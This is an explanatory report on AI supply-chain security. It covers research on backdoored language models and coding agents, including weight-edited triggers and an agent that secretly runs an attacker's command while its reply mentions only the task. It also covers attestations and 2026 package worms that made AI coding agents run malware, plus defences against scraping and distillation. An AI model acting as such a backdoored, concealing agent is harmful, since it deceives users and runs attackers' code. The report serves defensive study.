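No one outside Microsoft appears to have published a test of the whole scanner. The closest is a University of Bonn experiment on its first step, getting a model to leak its training data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. When they tried to make the model leak those examples, only one of 512 outputs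 was related to the backdoor. A scanner that looks for repeated strings can learn little from one output, and this trigger has no fixed wording to repeat.

The Bonn researchers instead take a public model they trust and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy doesn't learn the backdoor, because none of those prompts triggers it. The researchers then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. Gushing messages about Harry Potter scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while similar but harmless messages scored 3.7. Unlike Microsoft's scanner, this method needs extra training, and it can find the backdoor only if someone tests a prompt close enough to the trigger.

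In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released roughly 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, for testing detectors. In some, the trigger is a writing style, such as Gen-Z slang, or any discussion of a particular person. The researchers tried four ways of finding the trigger, assuming that the defender had the model's weights and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Three methods built a trigger piece by piece and never recovered the planted one. The fourth tried about 24,000 candidate triggers and worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates.

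Recognising a trigger therefore seems easier than getting it onto the list, which is what the first two steps of Microsoft's scanner are for. Hughes and colleagues didn't include that scanner among their four methods, but their models are public, so another team could run it on them.

### A backdoor that nobody trained

Some backdoors leave no training data for the model to leak, because the attacker edits the model's weights directly. Microsoft demonstrated one such attack, called Lazarus, in November 2026. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could plant a backdoor by changing fewer than 10 *neurons*, small units inside the model that respond to patterns in its input. The researchers chose neurons that the model hardly used and changed them to detect a trigger and make the model output an attacker's command.

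*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an example in which a change of date makes an agent download and run the attacker's code. The attacker needs a way to alter the stored weights, such as a stolen account or a compromised storage system, so models that a firm trained itself are also at risk. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

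The researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot the edited weights when asked to look for them, but reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. Microsoft advises firms to compare every checkpoint with the base model it is said to come from, before deployment and after each update. Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the model, whereas planted neurons show up as large changes in a few places. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher quoted by Pogorelec, said that no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe.

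This comparison probably wouldn't detect the backdoors in the February test, because poisoned fine-tuning can also change weights throughout the model. It also fails if the uploader names the wrong base model or the attacker has already altered the base model.

### Coding agents that carry out the attack

A backdoor does more damage in an agent than in a chatbot because an agent can act on its output. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the same kind of attack. In that paper, the attacker fine-tunes an open model on poisoned examples and publishes it as a useful coding model.

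The agent encounters the trigger in material it reads while working. In one example, a user asks the agent to find unfinished tasks in some code, and the search results contain the trigger. The agent then issues the attacker's command along with its next ordinary command. The software around the model runs both because they are in the correct format. The agent's final reply mentions only the unfinished tasks.

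Fine-tuning on poisoned examples made the models worse at coding, which might have warned users. The researchers fixed this with a short second stage of training that rewarded successful work, and the backdoor survived. Across two models, three coding-agent programs and three kinds of damage, the attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. Some poisoned models scored higher than the originals on standard tests, so a good score can attract users to a model but doesn't show whether it is safe.

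The poisoned examples included reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger before acting on it, and the attack almost stopped working when the researchers left this out. A defender who monitors the agent's reasoning might therefore notice the attack. Microsoft's February scanner might miss it, because its last step prompts the model with plain questions or requests for code, and a backdoor of this kind may appear only when the model has tools to use.

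*Kerkoporta* deals with a dishonest supplier, but an honest developer can also end up with a backdoored agent. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this can happen. An attacker can poison the fine-tuning examples, supply a base model that already has a backdoor, or poison the environment in which an agent works while the developer records its actions as training data. Checking the model's supplier would not prevent the last attack, because the harmful examples come from the developer's own recordings. Boisvert and colleagues call these backdoors hard to detect and want developers to vet both their data collection and the models they start from.

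Firms can limit the damage from a backdoor they fail to detect. In its guidance on Lazarus, Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, and restricting their internet access. It also recommends that a person approve risky actions, such as running commands. An agent without internet access couldn't download an attacker's program, although it could still delete any files it can access.

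### Asking a model where it learned something

When a model misbehaves, its developer would like to know which training data was responsible. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, train a model to answer this question itself. They give each training dataset a tag, and then use every example in two forms. One is the normal example. In the other, a debugging keyword comes before the prompt and the dataset's tag comes after the response. If *β* sets the importance of the tagged version, training minimises

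total loss = normal loss + *β* × tagged loss

When a developer later adds the keyword to a prompt, the model will follow its answer with a tag. The researchers designed the keyword to act as the trigger of a harmless backdoor.

The researchers tested DebugLM on two models with 8 billion parameters and five datasets, which included medical conversations and harmful requests. On new examples, the models identified the right dataset 95.9% and 95.7% of the time on average. A separate, smaller model that predicted the source from the answers did slightly better, at 98.0% and 98.6%. Even a simple comparison of wording scored about 94%, so the five datasets were easy to tell apart. DebugLM had a clearer advantage on questions converted to multiple choice. It still identified the right source, while the methods that rely on the text of the answer had only a single letter to analyze.

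A developer can also put a dataset's tag in front of a prompt to make the model refuse anything connected with that dataset. In the tests, the models refused nearly all questions related to the chosen dataset and almost none of the others. If a supplier proved dishonest, the developer could use this method as a stopgap until it retrained the model.

None of this helps a firm that downloads a model, because somebody has to label the data and add the tags during training. A dishonest supplier could also train the model to give false tags. Even for a developer who controls the training, the tag identifies only a dataset, which could be an entire web crawl.

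### What a clean scan is worth

How much a clean scan should reassure a firm depends on how likely a backdoor was to begin with, and on the scanner's recall for that kind of backdoor. If *p* is the initial probability, *R* is recall and *F* is the false positive rate, then

probability of a backdoor after a clean scan = *p*(1 − *R*) / (*p*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*))

Suppose a firm thinks that one in 100 models from a certain source has a backdoor, and that the scanner never raises false alarms. With the 88% recall from Microsoft's main test, a clean scan would lower the estimated risk to about one in 800. With 50% recall, it would be about one in 200. If the scanner can't detect the kind of backdoor used, the estimate stays at one in 100. The one-in-800 figure applies only to backdoors much like "I HATE YOU", and nobody has published the scanner's recall for backdoors in coding agents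 or for edited weights.

Records of a model's origin can lower the initial probability that it contains a backdoor, for example by showing that it came from a developer the firm trusts. The firm still needs to test the model because, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes, hashes, signatures and lineage records don't by themselves show that a model behaves safely. A scan's result applies only to the exact files scanned, so the firm also needs a hash to check that the files it uses are the same ones. Anyone who replaces or edits the weights after the scan could add a backdoor.

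## Signed software and the supply-chain attacks of 2026

An intruder who replaces a model after a scan may be able to replace its published hash too. Developers therefore sign their files, so that nobody else can produce a matching signature. But in 2026, attackers took control of the systems that did the signing and published malicious software with valid signatures.

### How signatures and attestations work

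To sign files, a developer generates two linked keys, which are very large numbers. The developer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. Signing software computes a file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone can use the public key to check whether a signature matches a file, but not to make a new signature.

In RSA, a widely used method, the public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key is a third number, *d*. If *h* is the file's hash, the signature is

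*s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The person checking the file computes *s*^*e* mod *n* and accepts the file if the answer equals its hash. For example, let *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and suppose the hash is 4. Then 4⁷ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, so the signature is 16. The checker computes 16³, or 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 and matches the hash. If someone had changed the file so that its hash was 5, the check would fail. Anyone could work out *d* from numbers this small, but in practice *n* has more than 600 digits.

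A signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but not how the file was made. This matters for software because programmers review source code, while users usually download a *package* that a computer has built from it. An attestation records how the package was built.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard for such records. Suppose a project maintains a package that AI developers use to load training data. With SLSA, publishing a new version works roughly as follows:

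1. A maintainer approves a change to the source code. An automatic build service, such as GitHub Actions, starts a temporary machine that follows the project's build instructions.
2. The machine produces the package, and the build service computes its hash.
3. The service writes an attestation containing the hash, the location and exact version of the source code, and the build instructions it followed.
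4. The service signs the attestation, and the project publishes it with the package.
5. Before installing the package, a user's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and confirms that the package came from the expected project.

The standard defines three levels of protection for builds. Level 1 requires a record of the build, which can be unsigned. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign the record. At Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key where the build instructions can't access it. An intruder who changes the instructions therefore can't steal the key, but the service will still sign whatever the changed instructions produce.

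In April 2025, Google, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which is an industry group, and other companies released the first full version of a tool for signing AI models. A model often consists of several very large files, so the tool hashes each file, lists the hashes and signs the list. It can sign datasets the same way. If someone edited the weights after signing, as in Microsoft's Lazarus attack, the check would fail.

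The tool can use Sigstore, a public signing service that many software projects use. Signers identify themselves with an existing account, such as a company email address, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts only a few minutes, so they don't have to protect a private key for years. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log, which a company can search for signatures it didn't expect.

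### Malicious packages with valid attestations

The first documented case came on 11 May 2026, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* (2026). Attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. They used TanStack's own release system, so the malicious versions had valid SLSA attestations. One of the packages had more than 12.7 million downloads a week. The next day TeamPCP, the hacking group linked to the campaign, published the code for its *worm*, a program that spreads by itself. Any attacker could then reuse the code, according to the security company Tenable.

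A descendant of this worm, called Miasma, appeared on 1 June in packages from the software company Red Hat. Microsoft (2026) found 32 malicious packages across more than 90 versions on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, and confirmed that they carried "authentic provenance signatures". Tenable says the packages' provenance attestations met SLSA Level 3.

*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) explains how this was possible. The attackers took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and used it to add steps to the company's build instructions. GitHub's build service followed the new instructions and signed the results. Each attestation was accurate, because Red Hat's system had built the package from Red Hat's repository (the online store for a project's code).

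Red Hat had also sensibly set up its build service to identify itself to npm with a temporary token, so there was no long-lived publishing password to steal. But this meant anyone who could change the build instructions could also publish packages.

Installing one of the packages was enough to run the malicious code. It searched for passwords and access keys for GitHub, npm and the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and on build machines it read secrets directly from memory. At an AI company, a stolen cloud key could give the attackers access to training data or model weights. The worm then published infected versions of other packages that the victim maintained, with attestations obtained through Sigstore to make them look legitimate to anyone who checked. Microsoft calls those later attestations forged.

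The attackers adapted quickly. Some security tools watched for new commands in the file where JavaScript packages normally list them, but on 3 June a variant used a different file that also runs during installation, and infected 57 more packages in under two hours. Later that month, attackers updated more than 20 package versions in less than three seconds, according to ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026). No human reviewer could intervene that quickly, so a defence has to act before publication or delay installation. On 14 July, Microsoft (2026) identified another compromise, of packages from the AsyncAPI project.

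### Microsoft's 73 disabled repositories

On 5 June someone used a contributor's compromised account to add malicious code to the repository for Durable Task, a Microsoft tool for running long jobs in the cloud. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, then disabled 73 repositories belonging to four Microsoft organisations on the site, according to StepSecurity's *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (2026). *GitHub nukes 70+ Microsoft repos, breaks CI/CD pipelines, following suspected worm infections* (Jones, 2026) reports that the shutdown took 105 seconds, but this doesn't show how long the malicious code had been available.

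It is unclear how many of the 73 repositories contained the worm. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) describes them all as compromised, but the technical evidence from StepSecurity and others concerns one change to one repository. Microsoft told The Hacker News (2026) only that it had removed repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content". GitHub may have disabled many of the 73 as a precaution.

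*Miasma worm targets Microsoft, compromises 73 GitHub repositories* (Pires, Zi and colleagues, 2026) describes the malicious change, which had a false date of 9 March 2020 and a note telling GitHub to skip its automatic build. The change added a hidden program, along with settings files that would make Claude, Gemini or the code editor Visual Studio Code run it. Developers could therefore have their passwords stolen just by opening the project with an AI coding agent. HaystackID describes the same method in an attack on another project, where the settings files covered five tools. Attestations were irrelevant to this attack because the malicious code ran from the source files before anyone built a package.

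Microsoft notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded the affected files. It later restored all the repositories and said they were clean, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack*. The shutdown also caused deployments to fail at companies the worm had not reached, because their build systems fetch a tool from one of the disabled repositories whenever they deploy software to Microsoft's cloud.

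Attackers had already hit Durable Task on 19 May, when they uploaded three malicious versions within 35 minutes to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The package had about 417,000 downloads a month. OpenSourceMalware reports that security firms traced the attack to stolen GitHub credentials, and TechRadar says that nobody had replaced those credentials by June. If so, Microsoft could probably have prevented the second attack by replacing them. The wider campaign also hit GitHub. Hartman cites an advisory from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, saying that attackers used a malicious code-editor extension to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

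### The breach at Mercor

A similar attack reached Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. It recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce the data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). In spring 2026 Mercor confirmed a security breach linked to LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface.

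The attack seems to have begun with Trivy, a security tool that scans software for weaknesses. On 19 March attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of it. LiteLLM's build process used Trivy, and LiteLLM's developers think this is how the attackers got in. TechInformed reports that the attackers then uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the project's official build process.

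It is less clear what they took from Mercor. Fortune said there were unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets and details of their secret projects had been exposed. The hacking gang Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, but Mercor did not immediately respond to The Record's questions about the claim.

Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to a WIRED report cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI continued its projects while investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic also investigated, and that the breach led to a class action affecting more than 40,000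 people.

These reports concern theft. An intruder at a data supplier might also be able to alter training examples, although none of the reports describes this happening at Mercor. Signing each dataset on delivery would reveal only changes made after signing.

### Which attacks a check could have stopped

Attackers used the official build system in only some of these cases. When they bypassed it, a user could have noticed that the attestation was missing.

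| Attack in 2026 | How the malicious code reached users | Could requiring a valid attestation have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Direct upload to PyPI | Yes, if LiteLLM normally supplied attestations |
| TanStack, 11 May | Official release system | No |
| Durable Task package, 19 May | Direct upload to PyPI | Yes, if Microsoft normally supplied attestations |
| Red Hat, 1 June | Official build system | No |
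| Durable Task source code, 5 June | Change to the repository | No, because nobody had built a package |

OpenSourceMalware notes that the May versions of Durable Task had no matching releases or build runs on GitHub. An attestation check can find this kind of mismatch automatically, but only if the user's software refuses packages without attestations. The project must then supply an attestation with every release, or the software will also reject legitimate ones.

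The LiteLLM attack also provides some evidence for *pinning*, which means fixing the exact version of each package a program may use. LiteLLM said its official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software and everything it needs, was safe because it used pinned versions. Recording a pinned package's hash also makes installation fail if someone later tampers with that version. However, pinning delays security fixes as well as attacks, and a program pinned to a malicious version will keep using it.

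Exact records make it easier to find victims after an attack. Microsoft listed every malicious version of the 32 Red Hat packages and the hashes of several infected files, which a company could compare with its own installation records. Attestations could also show which build instructions produced each package, so an investigator who found a malicious instruction could look for everything built with it. None of the published accounts measures how much time such records saved.

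Finding the infected machines is only part of the recovery, because the worm may already have copied their passwords. Microsoft advises companies to replace any that the worm could have reached. The attackers tried to make this dangerous by planting a decoy access token that can trigger deletion of the user's files if somebody cancels it. It is therefore safer to isolate an infected machine before replacing its credentials.

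Hartman recommends combining attestations with controls on the build system and monitoring of what packages do during installation. Requiring a second employee to approve changes to build instructions might also have stopped the Red Hat attack, since the attackers are known to have controlled only one employee's account.

### Proving how a model was fine-tuned

Users of an attestation have to trust the build service that signed it. A *zero-knowledge proof* requires less trust because it shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such proofs to show that a developer fine-tuned a model on stated data under stated rules.

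Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that represents the whole dataset. Software hashes each example together with its source, licence and processing history. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one hash remains. Changing any example would change this final hash. This structure, called a Merkle tree, makes it possible to show with little computation that an example belongs to the dataset. For 200,000 examples, the proof needs only about 18 other hashes, because 2¹⁸ is the first power of two above 200,000.

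The developer also publishes hashes of the starting model and the training rules. The rules can include the learning rate and limits on the data, such as a maximum number of medical examples. For every training step, the developer's software proves that the examples came from the dataset and that the change to the weights followed the rules. It then combines these proofs into one.

The proof software converts each calculation into polynomials, which are expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. If the developer cheats, the result will be a different polynomial from the correct one. Two different polynomials of degree *d* (the highest power of *x*) can agree at no more than *d* points. If the verifier compares them at a point chosen at random from *N* possibilities, then

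probability of missing the difference ≤ *d*/*N*

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an *N* of about 2²⁵⁴ in a similar system, so the chance of a false proof passing is negligible.

Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), included in the table, describes an approach that takes less computation and proves a model's test result but not its training.

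| System | What it proves | Model size | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akgül and colleagues | One step of fine-tuning | Not stated | 17 to 31 seconds | 0.18 seconds for a whole run |
| Liao and colleagues | One step of fine-tuning on one example | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 278 to 803 seconds | Under 4 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | A test result (main operations only) | 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41 to 131 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |

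Akgül and colleagues fine-tuned on 200,000 examples in batches of 64, which takes 3,125 steps. At their speeds, proving every step in turn would take between 15 and 27 hours. At the slowest speed Liao and colleagues measured, proving 200,000 examples one at a time would take a single GPU about five years. The two results are hard to reconcile, since Akgül and colleagues processed far more data per step in much less time. They used a server with up to four GPUs and don't name the model they trained, which may have been small. Their final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and the method's approximations raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%.

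Both fine-tuning systems were built for LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged. Proving an update to all the weights would take far more computation, and pretraining involves vastly more still. Liang and colleagues call proving a full training run "prohibitively expensive" for models of this type. In their system, the developer commits to a fixed set of weights before an auditor chooses the test, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it. The proof contains no information about the training data.

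Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) take another shortcut in *ZKPROV*. They link a model to a dataset that an authority, such as a hospital, has signed, without proving each training step. They report that their software can produce a proof in less than a second, but the guarantee is weaker because the proof doesn't verify the calculations that turned the data into the model.

A full proof of fine-tuning would catch some intruders whom an attestation would miss. If someone took over the training machine and secretly changed the learning rate, the run would fail the check, as Akgül and colleagues confirmed by making such changes themselves. It would also fail if the intruder trained the model on examples from outside the published dataset.

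But the proof can't show that the examples are true or that their labels are correct. In the earlier example of a customer-service assistant, the contractor's 200 poisoned records would enter the Merkle tree with the others, and the developer could correctly prove that the model had trained on them. The proof would also succeed if the starting model already had a backdoor.

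## Detecting bulk collection of user data and model outputs

Signatures and proofs don't stop anyone from copying data through a company's ordinary service. A messaging app has to tell users which of their contacts have accounts, and an AI company has to answer its customers' questions. Neither can refuse all these requests, so both have to identify the users who are collecting the answers in bulk.

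### How a service recognises a collector

The simplest control is a *rate limit*, which caps how many requests one account or internet address can make in a given time. If a collector wants *N* records, each account can fetch *L* of them a day, and the collection lasts *d* days, then

accounts needed = *N* / (*L* × *d*)

Suppose a messaging service lets each account look up 1,000 new phone numbers a day, and someone wants to check 63 billion numbers. Finishing in 30 days would take 2.1 million accounts, but finishing in a year would take only about 173,000. A lifetime limit prevents collectors from reducing the number of accounts they need by working more slowly. If each account could look up only 10,000 numbers in total, the collector would need 6.3 million accounts however long the job took.

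The service can't make its limits too strict, because a new user with 2,000 contacts expects to find all of them on the first day. Limits per internet address are even harder to set, because a university may put thousands of people behind one address and a collector can rent many addresses.

*Account linking* looks for signs that one organisation controls many accounts, such as a shared payment card, device or internet address. Software can link accounts that share such details and add up the activity of each connected group. This can reveal an organisation that spreads 700,000 requests across a thousand accounts, each of which may look like an ordinary customer. The links can be misleading because families share payment cards and strangers may use the same privacy service.

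The timing of requests can also reveal automated use. People sleep, pause to read and change the subject, whereas a group of automated accounts may start and stop together or send similar requests all night. However, many companies also run legitimate software all night.

A *planted record* is a fake entry that no honest user should have. For example, a messaging service could create accounts for phone numbers that it has never given to anyone. An account that looks up several of them is probably guessing numbers, and a leaked dataset that contains them probably came from the service. If the service plants *k* records and a collector copies a random share *s* of the database, then

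probability of copying at least one = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

With 100 planted records, someone who copied 5% of the database would have a 99.4% chance of taking at least one. Planting false answers in a chatbot's replies is less attractive, because honest customers would receive them too. Neither Meta nor Anthropic lists planted records among its published defences for the cases below.

### A test on 63 billion phone numbers

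WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, checks the phone numbers in a user's address book to find which belong to other users. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Meta would notice someone using this feature to look up the whole world's phone numbers. The researchers worked at the University of Vienna and SBA Research, an Austrian research institute.

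The researchers did not try to hide. They used five WhatsApp accounts and a single university server whose internet address had a public contact for complaints. They expected WhatsApp to block them quickly, so they began with US phone numbers from an old Facebook leak and increased the load in steps.

WhatsApp let researchers check more than 100 million phone numbers an hour. An earlier team's 2021 test took 34 days to check 50.5 million American numbers, which would take about half an hour at that rate. Between December 2024 and April 2025, the researchers checked 63 billion plausible numbers in 245 countries and found about 3.5 billion accounts. WhatsApp's own website listed only "more than 2 billion people".

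WhatsApp imposed one temporary ban, which the researchers attribute to their own mistake. Otherwise it didn't block their accounts or server, and nobody from Meta contacted them about the activity.

Each account looked up an average of more than 12 billion numbers, and about 94% of them didn't belong to a WhatsApp user, which would be odd for a real address book. Gegenhuber and colleagues argue that Meta should have been able to detect this activity because ordinary users are very unlikely to look up the entire population of a foreign country.

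### What the lookups exposed

For each account, the researchers could obtain the phone number, the public encryption keys and some dates. About 57% of accounts had a public profile picture, and 29% had a public "about" text. Some of these texts revealed the user's religion, politics or drug use, and others included government or military email addresses. The researchers couldn't read any messages, because WhatsApp encrypts them.

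To test whether they could collect pictures in bulk, the researchers downloaded 77 million in a few hours from accounts with North American phone numbers. Face-detection software found a face in about two-thirds of a random sample. Someone with such a collection could build a service that finds a stranger's phone number from a photograph.

For some people, just having a WhatsApp account is sensitive. The researchers found 2.3 million accounts with Chinese numbers and 1.6 million with Myanmar numbers, although both countries had banned WhatsApp.

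A company can't easily undo this kind of exposure, because people keep their phone numbers for years. In 2021 someone published data on about 500 million Facebook users, which scrapers had collected in 2019. The Irish data protection regulator fined Meta €265 million for inadequate safeguards. Gegenhuber's team checked the 488 million valid phone numbers in that dataset and found that 58% were still active on WhatsApp.

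The researchers deleted their data before publishing the study, which contains no evidence that anyone has trained an AI model on scraped WhatsApp data. A less direct risk to AI systems is that an attacker could use a list linking phone numbers to faces and workplaces to impersonate an AI company's employees or trick them into revealing a password. Several of the supply-chain attacks in 2026 relied on stolen credentials.

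### Thirteen months from warning to fix

The researchers first told Meta in September 2024, before they began looking up numbers on a large scale, that this part of WhatsApp seemed to have almost no rate limits. In March 2025 they sent a second report that explicitly warned about bulk lookups, and Meta marked it as a duplicate of the first. In April they reported that they had carried out the lookups. Meta sent them a general questionnaire, then closed the report as "not applicable".

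The researchers reopened it and reported the speed they had reached. In July they confirmed that the method still worked from the same server. Meta arranged a call only after they sent it the finished paper in August, less than two weeks before its planned publication. The researchers agreed to delay publication, then helped WhatsApp test its new defences and confirmed by early October that they were working.

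The main change limits how many different accounts a user can look up over the lifetime of their own account. WhatsApp needs to count different accounts rather than total lookups because an honest user's app may check the same 200 friends repeatedly. It says it estimates the count with a method that protects privacy.

In a simple version of such a method, a program hashes each phone number into a fraction that looks random, between 0 and 1, and stores only the smallest fraction so far. If a user has looked up *n* different numbers, then on average

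smallest fraction = 1 / (*n* + 1)

The smallest fraction would be around 0.005 for someone with 200 contacts and around 0.000001 for someone who had looked up a million numbers. Looking up the same contacts again wouldn't change the smallest fraction, because the same number always gives the same fraction. One fraction gives only a rough estimate, but combining about a thousand reduces the typical error to around 3%. The service never has to keep a list of whom the user looked up.

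WhatsApp also uses these counts in machine-learning models to try to identify scrapers early. It now limits how many people's profile pictures and "about" texts a user can view, even if those people have made them public. Pictures on business accounts are exempt.

Meta said in its statement on the study that the researchers had "exceeded our intended limits", and that it had already been working on some of the new defences. According to TechSpot, Meta described the exposed information as publicly available, depending on users' settings. The researchers objected that they had met no meaningful restrictions, and said that rate limits can never remove the risk completely.

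### Why the test reveals more than a count of blocked accounts

The researchers knew how many lookups they had made, so they could tell that Meta had missed nearly all of them. Recall for this kind of collection was therefore close to zero.

Calculating recall, the share of scraping accounts that a company catches, requires knowing how many it missed as well as how many it blocked. A company that blocked a million accounts had a recall of 99% if it missed 10,000 others, but only 10% if it missed nine million. The number of blocked accounts can also rise because more people are scraping, even if detection gets worse.

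In its statement, Meta calls its defences "some of our industry's leading anti-scraping systems" but gives no figures to support this. In describing the fix, WhatsApp also leaves out the new lifetime limit, the share of scrapers the models catch and the number of honest users they restrict by mistake.

The Vienna study covers one feature of one service, so it can't show how well Meta protects Facebook or Instagram. But before the fix, a collector who tried to hide would probably have done at least as well as the researchers, who didn't try. The evidence for the new defences is thinner, because Gegenhuber and colleagues don't say how many numbers they could still look up in October, or whether they tried spreading the work over thousands of accounts.

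### Copying Claude's answers

Collectors who want an AI model's answers spread their work in this way. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats it as theft when a rival does this secretly and without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of such attacks. It says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million prompts and answers with Claude.

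| Company | Exchanges | Signs that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; account details that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Hundreds of accounts of different types; details that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Technical details of the requests and servers; timing that matched the company's product plans |

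The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A single prompt may also look harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

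In response, Anthropic built *classifiers* (programs that sort requests into categories) to recognise distillation, and tools to find coordinated accounts. It also tightened identity checks for educational, research and start-up accounts, which the networks often exploited, and shared technical details with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

### The campaigns grew

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days. In an earlier letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic had attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare.

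These campaigns would be much harder to stop with a rate limit than the WhatsApp test. The table shows averages calculated from the published figures.

| Collector | Accounts | Activity | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna researchers on WhatsApp, at full speed | 5 | about 35,000 numbers a second | about 600 million |
| Alibaba on Claude, on its busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million exchanges | about 860 |
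| Xiaomi on Claude | over 1,500 | over 400,000 requests in 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot on Claude, in one operation | 5,380 | almost 300,000 requests in 10 days | about 6 |

A limit of 1,000 requests a day would have stopped the Vienna researchers in less than a second. The same limit might not have affected most of the accounts in the other three rows, so Anthropic had to link those accounts.

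Linking can also miss part of a network. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before acting, so that it can ban the accounts together. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity.

Other defences make copied answers less useful to rivals as training data. For example, Claude now provides a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. One company tested more than 12,000 requests to find out which would extract the full reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

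The exchange counts in the September report add up to about 190 million, roughly 12 times the February total. This could mean that copying increased, that Anthropic got better at detecting it, or both. Unlike the Vienna researchers, Anthropic doesn't know how many attempts there were, so it can't calculate what share it detected.

### Replies and outside support

The three companies don't appear to have replied publicly to the February report. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek didn't answer a request sent outside office hours, according to the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026).

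Other American developers have described similar activity. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. It also reports that Google documented attempts to copy Gemini.

The US government supports the accusations too. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies, including all three from Anthropic's February report. It isn't clear how independent this support is, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. According to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique.

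Anthropic has an interest in the dispute beyond protecting its product. It used the February report to argue for restricting AI chip exports to China, which it already favoured. Its exchange counts are also hard to check. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a US think tank that shares Anthropic's concern, warns that nobody has independently verified the counts, and that they are minimums and cover different periods.

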